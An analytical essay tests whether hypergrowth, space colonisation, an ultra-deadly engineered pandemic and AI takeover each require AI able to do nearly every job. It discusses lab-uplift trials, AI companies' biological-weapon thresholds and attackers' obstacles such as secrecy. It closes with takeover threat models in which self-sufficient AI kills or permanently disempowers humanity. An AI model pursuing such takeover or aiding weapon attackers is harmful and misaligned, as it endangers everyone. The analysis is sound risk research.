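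In his 2026 draft *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham is the most confident of the group that AGI would bring growth this fast. By AGI he means AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through robots. He supposes that the United States starts with 100 million of these AI workers and that their number doubles every year. He expects GDP to rise by a third in the first year, which looks too low, because doubling labour raises output by 59% if labour contributes two-thirds of output, as he assumes. As capital catches up, output comes close to doubling every year, and he expects this to continue until land, energy or minerals run short.

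When critics object that some bottleneck would prevent hypergrowth, Cunningham replies that if labour were still a bottleneck, AGI would not have arrived. This is true by his definition and supports the claim that AGI is sufficient for hypergrowth, but it doesn't show that AGI is necessary. An economy might grow almost as fast with AI that still couldn't do a few unimportant things.

The economists' results are least favourable to Newman if the elasticity between labour and capital is exactly one. In that case, given a published estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, Trammell and Korinek's equations and Erdil and Besiroglu's both imply that growth would accelerate without limit if machines did all research and accounted for a little over two-thirds of production. Capital accounts for about a third today, so machines would need to take over about half of the production that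 people now do. Trammell and Korinek treat an elasticity of exactly one as a borderline case. Below one, the remaining human work eventually stops the acceleration, though this might take a long time if the elasticity is only just below one.

### Chips, robots and power stations

Hypergrowth might need only a part of the economy that can reproduce itself, whereas Newman asks whether AI can do nearly everything. Robots and computers could mine and refine ore, make chips, build power stations and assemble more robots and computers. If this part of the economy doubled every year without human labour, it would soon be far larger than the rest, and the economy as a whole would grow very fast even if no machine could teach five-year-olds or manage a hotel.

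Trammell and Korinek show that hypergrowth is possible in principle without AI that can do nearly every job. In their model, machines can make more machines, but making consumer goods still requires human workers. The stock of machines grows as fast as the machines can copy themselves. The effect on consumption depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in making consumer goods. If it is below one, the shortage of workers limits consumption however many machines there are. If it is exactly one, consumption grows, but more slowly than the stock of machines. In that case, if capital contributes a third of the value of consumer goods, doubling the number of machines every year raises consumption by about 26% a year. For consumption to double every year, the number of machines would have to grow eightfold annually.

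It is therefore unclear whether this would count as hypergrowth. GDP includes new machines as well as consumer goods, and its growth is roughly the average growth of its parts, weighted by spending on each. A sector that accounts for 2% of spending and doubles in a year adds about two percentage points to growth. Computing power, for example, has already been doubling in less than a year, while spending on information-processing equipment is still under 2% of American GDP. To produce hypergrowth by itself, the self-reproducing part of the economy would have to account for most spending. That might happen if its owners kept reinvesting nearly everything. Output per person would then double every year, but most people would notice much smaller changes in what they could buy.

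Cotra has described how AI might gradually take over this part of the economy. In a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she looks at AI research and at AI production, by which she means everything needed to make and run AI systems, from chip factories and their suppliers to power plants. For each she defines three milestones, which makes six in all:

- Adequacy is the point at which removing all the humans would no longer reduce output to zero. Farming has never reached it, because tractors and combine harvesters without people would just stand in the fields.
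- Parity comes when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the humans would.
- Supremacy comes when removing the humans would actually increase output. Chess is already like this, since a person who helps a computer to choose its moves only gets in its way.

Cotra thought that AI had probably not yet reached adequacy in AI research, though she wasn't sure. She expected it to do so within a couple of years, with parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would then learn physical and industrial skills from far less data than current ones need, and production would follow as firms built enough robots. (Whether automated research would really come first is a separate question.)

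A self-reproducing economy seems to need only adequacy in AI production, as long as the machines copy themselves quickly enough. Adequacy doesn't guarantee that speed, because Cotra defines it as barely making progress without people. People could also keep helping for some years. If the sector employed 2% of all workers and needed people in proportion to its output, it could grow about fiftyfold, or between five and six doublings, before it employed everyone. It would probably run out of people with the right skills much sooner.

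Newman's best reply is that this part of the economy is extremely broad. It needs miners, chemists, electricians, builders, lorry drivers and people who can work out why a machine has stopped. Cotra similarly thinks that AI would need such a wide range of physical and scientific skills to achieve supremacy in AI production that people would also be useless at almost any other task with a measurable physical result, such as launching a rocket or mining ore.

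This reply is fairly convincing about physical and technical work. A robot that can maintain a chip factory can probably also fix a leaking pipe, and skills of this kind are likely to be among the last that AI acquires, though how late is very uncertain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the two disagree about when AI could keep itself going if everyone died. Cotra thinks it could be soon, while Lee thinks it may never happen. They disagree partly about robots and tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have but can't easily write down.

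But the reply doesn't cover work whose value depends on pleasing or reassuring people. Making chips doesn't require nannies, priests, actors or divorce lawyers. Some of these jobs might stay human even if AI could do them well, because customers want a person. If such jobs made up more than 5% of economic activity, AGI by Newman's definition might never arrive, since no AI could cost-effectively replace the people in them. Cunningham points out that the output of everything else could still double every year. So the objection probably succeeds against the exact figure of 95%, but it is much weaker against the broader idea that sustained hypergrowth needs AI with a very wide range of abilities, including most physical ones.

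Trammell and Korinek mention that one of them, in unfinished work on the supply chains for robots and computers, has so far found little sign of growth driven by machines that build machines. This is expected if AI production is still far from adequacy, but it is weak evidence about the next few years, because a sector this small could double several times before it much affected national statistics.

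### Companies built around AI

One objection to Newman's condition that AI must adapt itself to the job is that competition doesn't require this. A new company could organise itself around what AI does well and take customers from firms still trying to fit AI into jobs designed for people.

Ports changed in this way when shipping companies began putting goods into standard containers that a crane could lift. Engineers never built a machine that could carry sacks, barrels and crates out of a ship's hold as a docker did. An AI company might likewise need no office manager because it has no office, and far less recruitment, payroll and middle management because it employs hardly anyone. In the model, dropping an unneeded task has the same effect as automating it. If redesign removed half of the tasks that still needed people, output would rise fourfold at an elasticity of 0.5, even if AI did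 not improve.

This is a good argument against making adaptability part of the threshold for hypergrowth, because AI that can't do a large share of today's jobs might still replace the firms that contain them. It is less effective against the rest of Newman's case. Redesign can remove tasks that exist only because people do the work, but much work exists for other reasons. Someone or something still has to dig up copper, repair roofs and turn patients over in bed. A new company also buys from other companies, so it can't grow at 100% a year for long unless its suppliers do too, and nobody has yet worked out how to rebuild most of those suppliers' work around AI. AI Snake Oil makes the related point that each industry needs many complementary innovations before AI raises its productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these to take decades because people have to develop and adopt them. They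 might arrive much faster if AI could develop them itself, but AI that could redesign every industry, including its physical work, would already have most of the abilities that Newman's definition includes.

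## Does space colonisation require AI that can do nearly every job?

Newman argues that space colonisation, like hypergrowth, would require AI that can do nearly every job because of the supply chains involved. To survive without Earth, a colony would have to reproduce much of the world's supply chain in a place where nobody can breathe outdoors. It would need its own mines, refineries, farms, hospitals and chip factories, as well as factories to make the equipment for all of these. Too few people have the skills to do all this, and Newman thinks robots working under human supervision would probably not be enough.

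How convincing this is depends on what kind of colony he means.

| Kind of settlement | Work that people could do | Work that machines would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Outpost supplied from Earth | Nearly all of it, on site or from mission control | Nothing that needs advanced AI |
| Self-sustaining human settlement | Settlers could farm, teach, treat patients, govern and do difficult repairs | Most mining, refining and manufacturing, unless the population is very large |
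| Uncrewed industrial base that copies itself | People on Earth could design it, plan its growth, diagnose faults and, if it is on the Moon, steer its robots | Anything that can't wait for a signal from Earth, and most supervision once the base is large |
| Interstellar expansion | People could design and launch the craft, and a very large ship could carry a crew | Everything after launch, if there is no crew |

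An outpost supplied from Earth clearly doesn't need AGI. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, using food and spare parts sent from Earth. A Mars base that relied on regular deliveries would be far harder and more expensive, but it would depend on Earth in the same way. If such a base counted as colonisation, the claim that colonisation requires AGI would be false. Newman must therefore mean a colony that could survive if the deliveries stopped.

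How capable the AI must be also depends on distance from Earth. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, roughly 6 to 45 minutes for Mars, and more than eight years for the nearest star. Someone on Earth could guide a robot's hand on the Moon, though awkwardly, but could only send instructions to a robot on Mars and wait. The same factory would therefore need more capable AI on Mars than on the Moon.

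### A factory that copies itself

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes an uncrewed lunar factory that engineers designed during a ten-week study in 1980. The factory would grow from a 100-tonne "seed" landed on the Moon, which is about the mass four Apollo missions could have carried. Robots would melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs and dig up more soil for a chemical plant, which would separate out the useful elements. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and assembly robots would turn these into more machines, under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the factory would make its own weight in new equipment every year.

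If each factory builds only its own copy, the number of factories doubles every year. If all the factories work together on each new copy, each copy starts building others sooner, and the number grows about 2.7-fold a year. After ten years, the first method gives 512 factories and the second about 12,000. After 18 years, the second method would produce around 4 billion tonnes a year, which NASA's team compared to the world's industrial output. But these are working years, and the team's schedule allows two calendar years for each, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and is in the dark half the time.

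The team called the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude. They estimated that the computers would need roughly 2 gigabytes to run the factory and 34 gigabytes to store its description, which they thought was probably too much. An ordinary phone now exceeds both figures, but nobody has yet demonstrated robots that can mine, build and repair for years without help, so memory was evidently not the main obstacle.

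However, the team didn't think the factory had to run itself. Workers on Earth could control the machines directly, or the factory's computer could handle routine work while people supervised it. People could also live at the factory and help it reproduce.

The number of human supervisors has to grow with the number of factories. If each 100-tonne factory needs ten operators on Earth, the faster schedule requires about 124,000 operators after ten working years, no more than a large company employs. After 18 years it requires about 370 million, more than the population of the United States. Newman therefore seems right to doubt that supervised robots could manage growth on the largest scale, but they might be enough for a base of several thousand factories.

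### Industrial closure and the last few per cent

Industrial closure is the share of a settlement's parts and materials that it can make itself. For full closure, it also has to supply its own energy and control its own machines. Earlier studies that NASA's team reviewed estimated closure at 90% to 96% for space factories, although those factories made other products rather than copies of themselves. The remainder consists of light but hard-to-make items that engineers called "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

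Part of the difficulty is that some elements are scarce. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a conference paper on the same lunar factory, calculated how much soil it would have to process. For any one element,

kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery = (element's share of the machinery) ÷ (0.93 × element's share of the soil)

where 0.93 is the fraction of the element that they assumed the plant could recover. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so machinery that is half iron takes about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only about 14 parts per million, so machinery that is just 1% copper takes about 750 kilograms. The plant can extract several elements from the same soil, so whichever is hardest to get in the right quantity sets the total.

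Freitas and Zachary calculated that a factory designed around 18 elements could make all its own materials from 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. It would need 2,984 kilograms if it used the 84 elements in their estimate for American industry. But with every mixture of elements they tried, the factory could make 90% of its materials from 14 kilograms or less. They concluded that importing the last 5% to 10% from Earth might well be cheaper.

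These calculations cover only the raw elements. Chips weigh very little, but making them takes extremely pure chemicals, very precise machines and many specialised suppliers. One of the machines that print today's most advanced chips weighs more than the entire 100-tonne seed, although a lunar factory could probably use much cruder chips.

Being unable to make chips hardly matters for an outpost, because chips are easy to ship. But it could determine whether a settlement can survive alone. A colony that made 99.9% of its equipment by weight, but no chips, would eventually lose its computers and then everything they controlled. Stockpiling chips could delay this for decades but not prevent it.

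Imports also limit how fast a base can grow. At 95% closure, each new 100-tonne factory needs 5 tonnes from Earth, so one Apollo-sized delivery is enough for five factories. By the tenth working year on the faster schedule, the base would need about 62,000 tonnes of imports a year, or roughly 2,500 such deliveries. If it imported only chips, and chips made up a thousandth of its weight, it would need about 50 deliveries a year.

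Closing the gap is difficult because each new machine contains parts that may need further machines to make them. Suppose making each kind of part requires, on average, m kinds that were not already on the list of parts. The full list is then 1/(1−m) times as long as the original. It doubles if m is 0.5, grows a hundredfold if m is 0.99, and never ends if m is 1 or more. We know a complete list exists because people already make all the machines that make other machines in the world economy. But NASA's team said that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, and this is still the most important unknown in Newman's argument about space.

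A colony could reach 95% closure by weight with AI that did much less than Newman's 95% of economic activity, because the parts that are hardest to make weigh so little. Even full closure wouldn't require AI to do every job. Settlers could look after their own children, for example, and an uncrewed base wouldn't need childcare. As with hypergrowth, this weakens the case for the exact figure more than the case that AI would need a wide range of physical skills.

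### Building a colony slowly

People built the industrial economy on Earth without AI, so in principle they could build another one elsewhere, given enough time. On this view, AI affects only how quickly colonisation happens. *Autonomous Construction And Manufacturing*, a report from 2000, put the cost of human activity in space at millions of dollars an hour, and estimated that at the pace of the time it would take centuries instead of decades to build enough in space to supply Earth with terawatts of power. Launches have become much cheaper since then, but keeping people in space is still very expensive.

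Taken literally, this objection defeats the necessity claim. Hypergrowth and a pandemic that outruns a lockdown are fast by definition, but space colonisation could still succeed if a colony took 300 years to become independent. Newman could reasonably reply that he means colonisation within a few decades, but then the level of AI required would depend on the deadline. Less capable AI would be enough if the project could take another century.

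Slow colonisation is a counterexample to the claim that an independent colony is impossible without AGI, but it gives little reason to expect such a colony before AGI. A 300-year project started now would finish before AGI only if AGI is more than 300 years away.

Partial automation also shortens the project, with no sharp threshold. In 1981 Freitas and Zachary described a Japanese factory, due to open that year or shortly before, where robots would make other robots. Its owner, Fujitsu Fanuc, expected it eventually to need less than a tenth of the usual workforce. Suppose, for illustration, that an independent colony's supply chain would take ten million workers without AI, and that the work is spread evenly across tasks. AI that did 80% of the work would leave enough for two million people, and AI that did 95% would leave enough for half a million. Transporting half a million people to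 Mars and housing them there would still be an enormous undertaking, so AGI by Newman's definition might not be enough for a small independent colony.

### Technology that doesn't exist yet

Human-level AI might also be insufficient because colonisation depends on inventions that nobody has made. This is a much bigger problem for travel between stars than for a base on the Moon. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) identifies two obstacles to crewed interstellar flight: propulsion, and life support that can recycle everything for decades. An uncrewed craft needs no life support, which is one reason to expect machines to go first.

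Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation might send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could reach. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and launchers, which put more solar collectors into orbit around the sun, and the collectors beam back energy to speed up the mining. Assuming each batch of material takes five years to process, this dismantles the whole planet in about 31 years, mostly in the last four.

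The collectors then power the launch of the probes. If each probe's self-copying part weighs 30 grams, launching all the probes takes at most six hours of the sun's output, which explains the paper's title. If it weighs 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the launch takes between 754 and 11,400 years. The heavier version is still feasible for less ambitious projects. Launching one such probe at half the speed of light, with fission rockets to slow it down on arrival, takes about two minutes of the collectors' output.

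These results can't show whether colonisation needs AGI, because Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do any task that people can. They expect AI and self-copying machines to arrive over "the next few millennia", and the 31 years begin only after that. They also note that a ship carrying human couples and a factory would count as a self-copying probe, although it would weigh thousands of tonnes. So even interstellar expansion may not strictly need AGI, if a few people could run a factory able to rebuild everything on board.

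The claim that AGI is sufficient for space colonisation can be true even if colonisation needs technology that has not been invented yet, provided AGI could invent it. If AGI could develop a fusion rocket in 40 years, for example, a lack of AI capability would no longer prevent an interstellar voyage, though the voyage would still come decades after hypergrowth began. If only AI far beyond the human level could ever design the rocket, the claim would be false for interstellar expansion.

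Hypergrowth could supply both the money and a motive for going into space. The summary of the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* argues that a fast-growing machine economy would eventually produce more heat than Earth could safely radiate away, so some industry would have to move off the planet. This need would make people more likely to colonise space if they were able to, but it would not make the engineering easier.

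### Studying the engineering directly

Cotra has predicted that a vast population of superhuman AIs will probably have spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light a year or two after it starts inventing new technology. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Ho (2026) object that such forecasts examine how good AI will be but rarely how hard the technology is. They also doubt that economic growth is a good guide, and ask whether people would have spread to the stars if AGI made the world economy a hundred times larger. The same question applies to Newman's argument, because his definition of "AGI-complete" ties colonisation to hypergrowth.

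Denain and Ho propose that researchers precisely define a particular technology, such as a self-copying interstellar probe. The researchers would then state their assumptions about AI, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. Finally, they would estimate how long the project would take or what resources it would need, and see how the answer changes with the assumptions. Denain and Ho know of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double within weeks.

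Engineers have sometimes made correct predictions of this kind. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Denain and Ho admit that they chose examples that support their point and that the failures might look much worse. They also think it is easier to show that a plausible engineering path exists than to predict when anyone will follow it.

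One assumption they suggest is AI that can replace any remote worker. Such AI would fall short of Newman's AGI, so it would be a good test of the necessity claim. Researchers could ask whether a billion such workers, with the robots of 2026 and a few thousand people on site, could bring a lunar factory to full closure within 30 years. If they could, the necessity claim would be false for an uncrewed base, even with a deadline.

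## Does an ultra-deadly engineered pandemic require AI that can do nearly every job?

Newman's claim that an engineered pandemic would need AGI covers only ultra-deadly pandemics, which he thinks would take a whole team of broadly competent AIs. He grants that AI only a little better than what existed when he published his forecast in January 2025 might be enough for a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. AI has improved a great deal since then, so by his own account a pandemic of that scale may already be possible.

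### How much depends on "ultra-deadly"

COVID-19 killed less than 1% of the people it infected, and estimates that include uncounted deaths put its toll at roughly 20 to 30 million. A pandemic could be far deadlier than that without having a fatality rate well above 50%. If a disease infected half of the world's 8 billion people and killed 5% of them, 200 million people would die. At 30%, roughly the fatality rate of smallpox, 1.2 billion would die. Newman's argument does not imply that creating either disease would require AGI.

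His other condition is that the disease keeps spreading even under a strict lockdown. If each infected person would normally infect R others, and a lockdown prevents a share c of those infections, each infects R × (1 − c) others. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below one. A lockdown that prevents 80% of infections contains any disease with an R below 5, and one that prevents 90% contains any with an R below 10. The original strain of COVID-19 had an R of about 3. People would probably follow a lockdown much more carefully if the disease killed most of those who caught it.

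No known disease is both almost always fatal and very easily spread. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms but hardly ever passes between people, while measles spreads very easily but kills few of those it infects. An ultra-deadly pandemic would therefore require something new, which makes Newman's claim far more plausible for these pandemics than for engineered pandemics in general.

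The lockdown condition also means the threshold depends partly on how well people can defend themselves. Better vaccines, masks and ventilation would raise the level of AI attackers need.

### What human attackers could do themselves

AI doesn't need every skill an attack requires if the attackers have some of those skills themselves. In the earlier example of a project with fifty tasks, letting people do the five that AI learns last raised the chance that the project becomes possible before AGI from 8% to 96%. An attack might need only a handful of people to do the tasks that AI can't.

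Uplift from AI could therefore matter long before AI can run the whole project autonomously. Suppose attackers must get through ten stages and have a 50% chance at each. Their overall chance of success is about 0.1%. AI that raises the chance at every stage to 70%, without being able to complete any stage alone, raises the overall chance to 2.8%. AI that guarantees success at five stages but doesn't help with the other five raises it to 3.1%. Both make success about 30 times as likely, even though neither is anything like AGI.

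In this example, the project becomes less unlikely as AI improves, rather than becoming possible at a particular level of AI. But if the attackers have no chance of completing some stage without AI, the overall chance is zero until AI can do that stage. Newman's claim holds only if there is at least one such stage and AI learns to do it very late.

Whether such a stage exists depends on who the attackers are. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s. A programme of that size might need AI only for ideas its own scientists lacked, or not at all. But governments have little reason to want a disease that would kill most of their own citizens, and the few people who might want one, such as members of an apocalyptic cult, are unlikely to have thousands of specialists. A state programme could still refute the claim that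 such a pandemic requires AI that can do nearly every job, because motive doesn't affect what is possible. However, the attackers most likely to try would need much more from AI than a state would.

### Testing, secrecy and unpredictable spread

A defender of Newman can reply that the attackers' hardest problems depend little on how much biology they know. They would have to keep the project secret. They could not fully test how a new disease behaves in a human population without starting the outbreak, and could not reliably predict how it would spread or change afterwards.

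Of these points, secrecy supports Newman most, because each extra person makes exposure more likely. If each member of a team has a 2% chance of exposing the project, a team of ten keeps the secret 82% of the time, but a team of a hundred only 13% of the time. AI that could replace ninety of the hundred would make secrecy much easier to keep, and it would need a wide range of skills to do so.

The problems of testing and prediction support him less, because they come from a lack of information that AI able to do 95% of economic activity would share. Perhaps much better AI could predict the behaviour of a new disease from biological data alone, but that would take skill in biology, and being able to manage a hotel or repair a roof would not help. These obstacles make an ultra-deadly pandemic harder to cause, but they do not show that it becomes possible when AI reaches the level of AGI. The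 level needed could even be higher.

### What trials of uplift have found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use leading AI models as well, with the safety filters switched off.

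Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four (5.2%) in the AI group. The difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hindered.

AI seemed to help a little with parts of the work. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though the trial can't rule out either no benefit or more than a doubling.

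In the ten-stage example, a 1.4-fold improvement at every stage made overall success about 29 times as likely. The trial shows no sign that gains multiply this way. If they did, AI would have made people nearly three times as likely to complete all three core tasks, but the estimate from the same statistical model was only about 1.3 times as likely. One possible reason is that people who do well at one task tend to do well at the others, with or without AI.

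The trial was also less informative than its designers had hoped. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict the outcome, and most expected better results.

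| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This result gives Newman's argument some support. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors points out that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The participants had access to o3 and similar models, which barely helped them to finish. A model can evidently answer questions better than experts without being much help in getting an experiment to work.

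But five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks without any AI, which suggests that attackers could teach themselves some practical skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some of the AI group's difficulties were intellectual, because the models often made mistakes about genetic sequences and materials. Later models may make fewer of these mistakes, and avoiding them does not require skill at unrelated jobs such as plumbing or middle management.

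The trial's design makes it a poor guide to a real attack. Hong and colleagues made success easier by providing a working laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and not asking anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. But they tested novices, for only eight weeks, with models that are now more than a year old, so the trial could also understate the danger. They warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

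Other studies have found larger effects on computer-based tasks than in lab work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If so, trials with novices could understate how much AI would help a capable group of attackers.

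Earlier laboratory trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants, which found no evidence that AI helped, and one with ten, which found a slight trend in favour of AI. A newer trial, in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared how much the company's Beam model and a rival model helped novices write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. It involved few people, included no laboratory work and found no statistically significant difference between the models. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

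### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

AI companies also test their own models for dangerous biological abilities, and Anthropic's two thresholds roughly match Newman's distinction. Under the definition in the notes *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-1 covers weapons that already exist, while the second threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

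Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Its summary of the card treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic treats Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October, the same way. The CB-1 decision is a precaution, because Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident whether any model has passed that threshold.

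Anthropic gave more specific reasons for its CB-2 decision. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to come up with genuinely new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts.

The meaning of CB-2 changed in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and wrongly assumes that a shortage of top specialists is the only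 important bottleneck.

His objection matters here because the wording has shifted from uplift towards autonomy. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but still fell short of CB-2. Under the old wording, it might well have met the threshold. A model below CB-2 today could therefore still make a skilled team noticeably more dangerous.

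Even the new threshold is much lower than AGI. AI that could replace a few of the world's best biologists would reach it, even if it couldn't replace nurses, electricians or sales managers.

### Would a specialised biological model be enough?

Newman counts specialised models as AGI if together they can do nearly all work, but a biological model alone can do very little of that work. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can, but it can do almost no other job. So an AI can be skilled in biology without being generally skilled.

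Some people think fairly narrow biological skill would be dangerous enough. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, told Axios that only a small change separates work on gene therapies from making a virus more harmful (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026). But making a virus more harmful is much less than making it ultra-deadly. Jha also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, and Axios notes that experts disagree about the size of the risk.

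A specialised model would do only part of the work of engineering an ultra-deadly pathogen. Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 beat some of its larger models on one test of predicting the properties of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. But it struggled both to design anything new from those predictions and to do long, open-ended research. A specialised model would probably be most dangerous as uplift for people who could do the rest themselves.

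The best argument that an ultra-deadly pandemic needs broad AI is based on the weaknesses Anthropic's testers found in AI's ability to have new ideas, read evidence carefully and recognise when it might be wrong. These abilities aren't specific to biology, so AI that acquired them would probably also become much better at engineering, law and running a business. Attackers who lacked them might have to wait for AI that was good at a wide range of intellectual work.

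Attackers would not need AI that could do most physical work, because people could do the laboratory work. They also would not need AI that could look after children or reassure patients. Newman's 95% includes all these jobs, so AI could acquire every intellectual ability the attackers needed and still fall well short of AGI.

### Separate answers for lesser and ultra-deadly pandemics

A pandemic that is catastrophic but not ultra-deadly almost certainly doesn't require AGI. Such pandemics have occurred naturally, and AI far short of AGI may already make known weapons easier to produce. This doesn't mean that a novice with a chatbot could cause one. After seeing the results of the trial, Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They counted outbreaks, accidental or deliberate, that kill at least 100,000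 people or do $1 trillion of damage.

The forecasters also said how their answers would change if a repeat of the trial found much more uplift. If 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A tenfold rise in novices' success rate would make an outbreak only about four times as likely, so the forecasters evidently think other obstacles matter too. These are guesses about a rare event, but they give governments a reason to pay for safeguards on AI models and better detection of outbreaks well before AI transforms the economy.

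The claim that an ultra-deadly engineered pandemic requires AI that can do nearly every job is unproven and, taken literally, probably false. A small group with little expertise might well need AI that is good at most kinds of research, planning and technical judgement. A large team of experts would need less, and neither would need AI that could do nearly every job. It is very uncertain how far below AGI the required level is, and it may not be below AGI at all if nobody can predict how a new disease will spread. But the fact that humans still do many jobs would not be evidence that AI cannot yet enable such a pandemic.

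## Does AI takeover require AI that can do nearly every job?

Newman includes AI takeover among the outcomes that need AGI but never argues for this, so the best case for his claim comes from other people's work. That case starts from the fact that AI depends on a great deal of human labour. People mine the ore, make the chips, run the power stations and replace broken parts. AI that turned on these people before it could replace them would lose the hardware and power it runs on.

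How well this argument works depends on what happens to people after a takeover. AI might kill everyone and carry on alone, or it might take lasting control while people continue to work. A few people might also use AI to seize power. That isn't strictly an AI takeover, because people would be in charge, but it could be just as hard to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also separates extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but can never regain influence over civilisation's future. It warns that evidence of AI's potential to cause severe disruption is not enough to show that it could cause either outcome.

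### Extinction and self-sufficient AI

The argument from human labour is strongest for extinction. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence. She means a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace all this equipment, so AIs that killed everyone before they could do this work would soon stop running too.

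Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening, with a median of 50 years. He was thinking of delivery robots he had seen on a university campus six years earlier, which worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough but still aren't everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot as capable as a person to the hundreds of millions of cheap, easily repaired ones needed. Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their software than their hardware, so better AI could quickly make existing designs more useful.

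Like the self-reproducing machine economy that might produce hypergrowth, self-sufficient AI would need very broad physical skills but not Newman's full 95%. Unlike that economy, it could be slow and expensive. A small population of AIs that took fifty years to double, using robots that no employer would buy, would still outlive humanity. Lee says that if AIs needed only a thousand robot bodies, they could manage with ones that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them, but he doubts that so few would be enough.

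Self-sufficiency is harder to reach than AGI in one respect, because AI might be able to do all the work before people have built enough robots for it to control. Cotra expects this to delay self-sufficiency by no more than a couple of years, since AI companies and their suppliers would profit from automating quickly.

She also thinks AI might not need humanoid robots. Very capable AI scientists might direct people and machines in laboratories to develop tiny self-copying devices, partly based on biology. If that worked, AI could become self-sufficient while still unable to do most physical jobs, and the necessity claim would be false even for extinction. Lee thinks such technology could take decades to develop. Nobody has shown that it would work, so the possibility casts doubt on the claim but doesn't disprove it.

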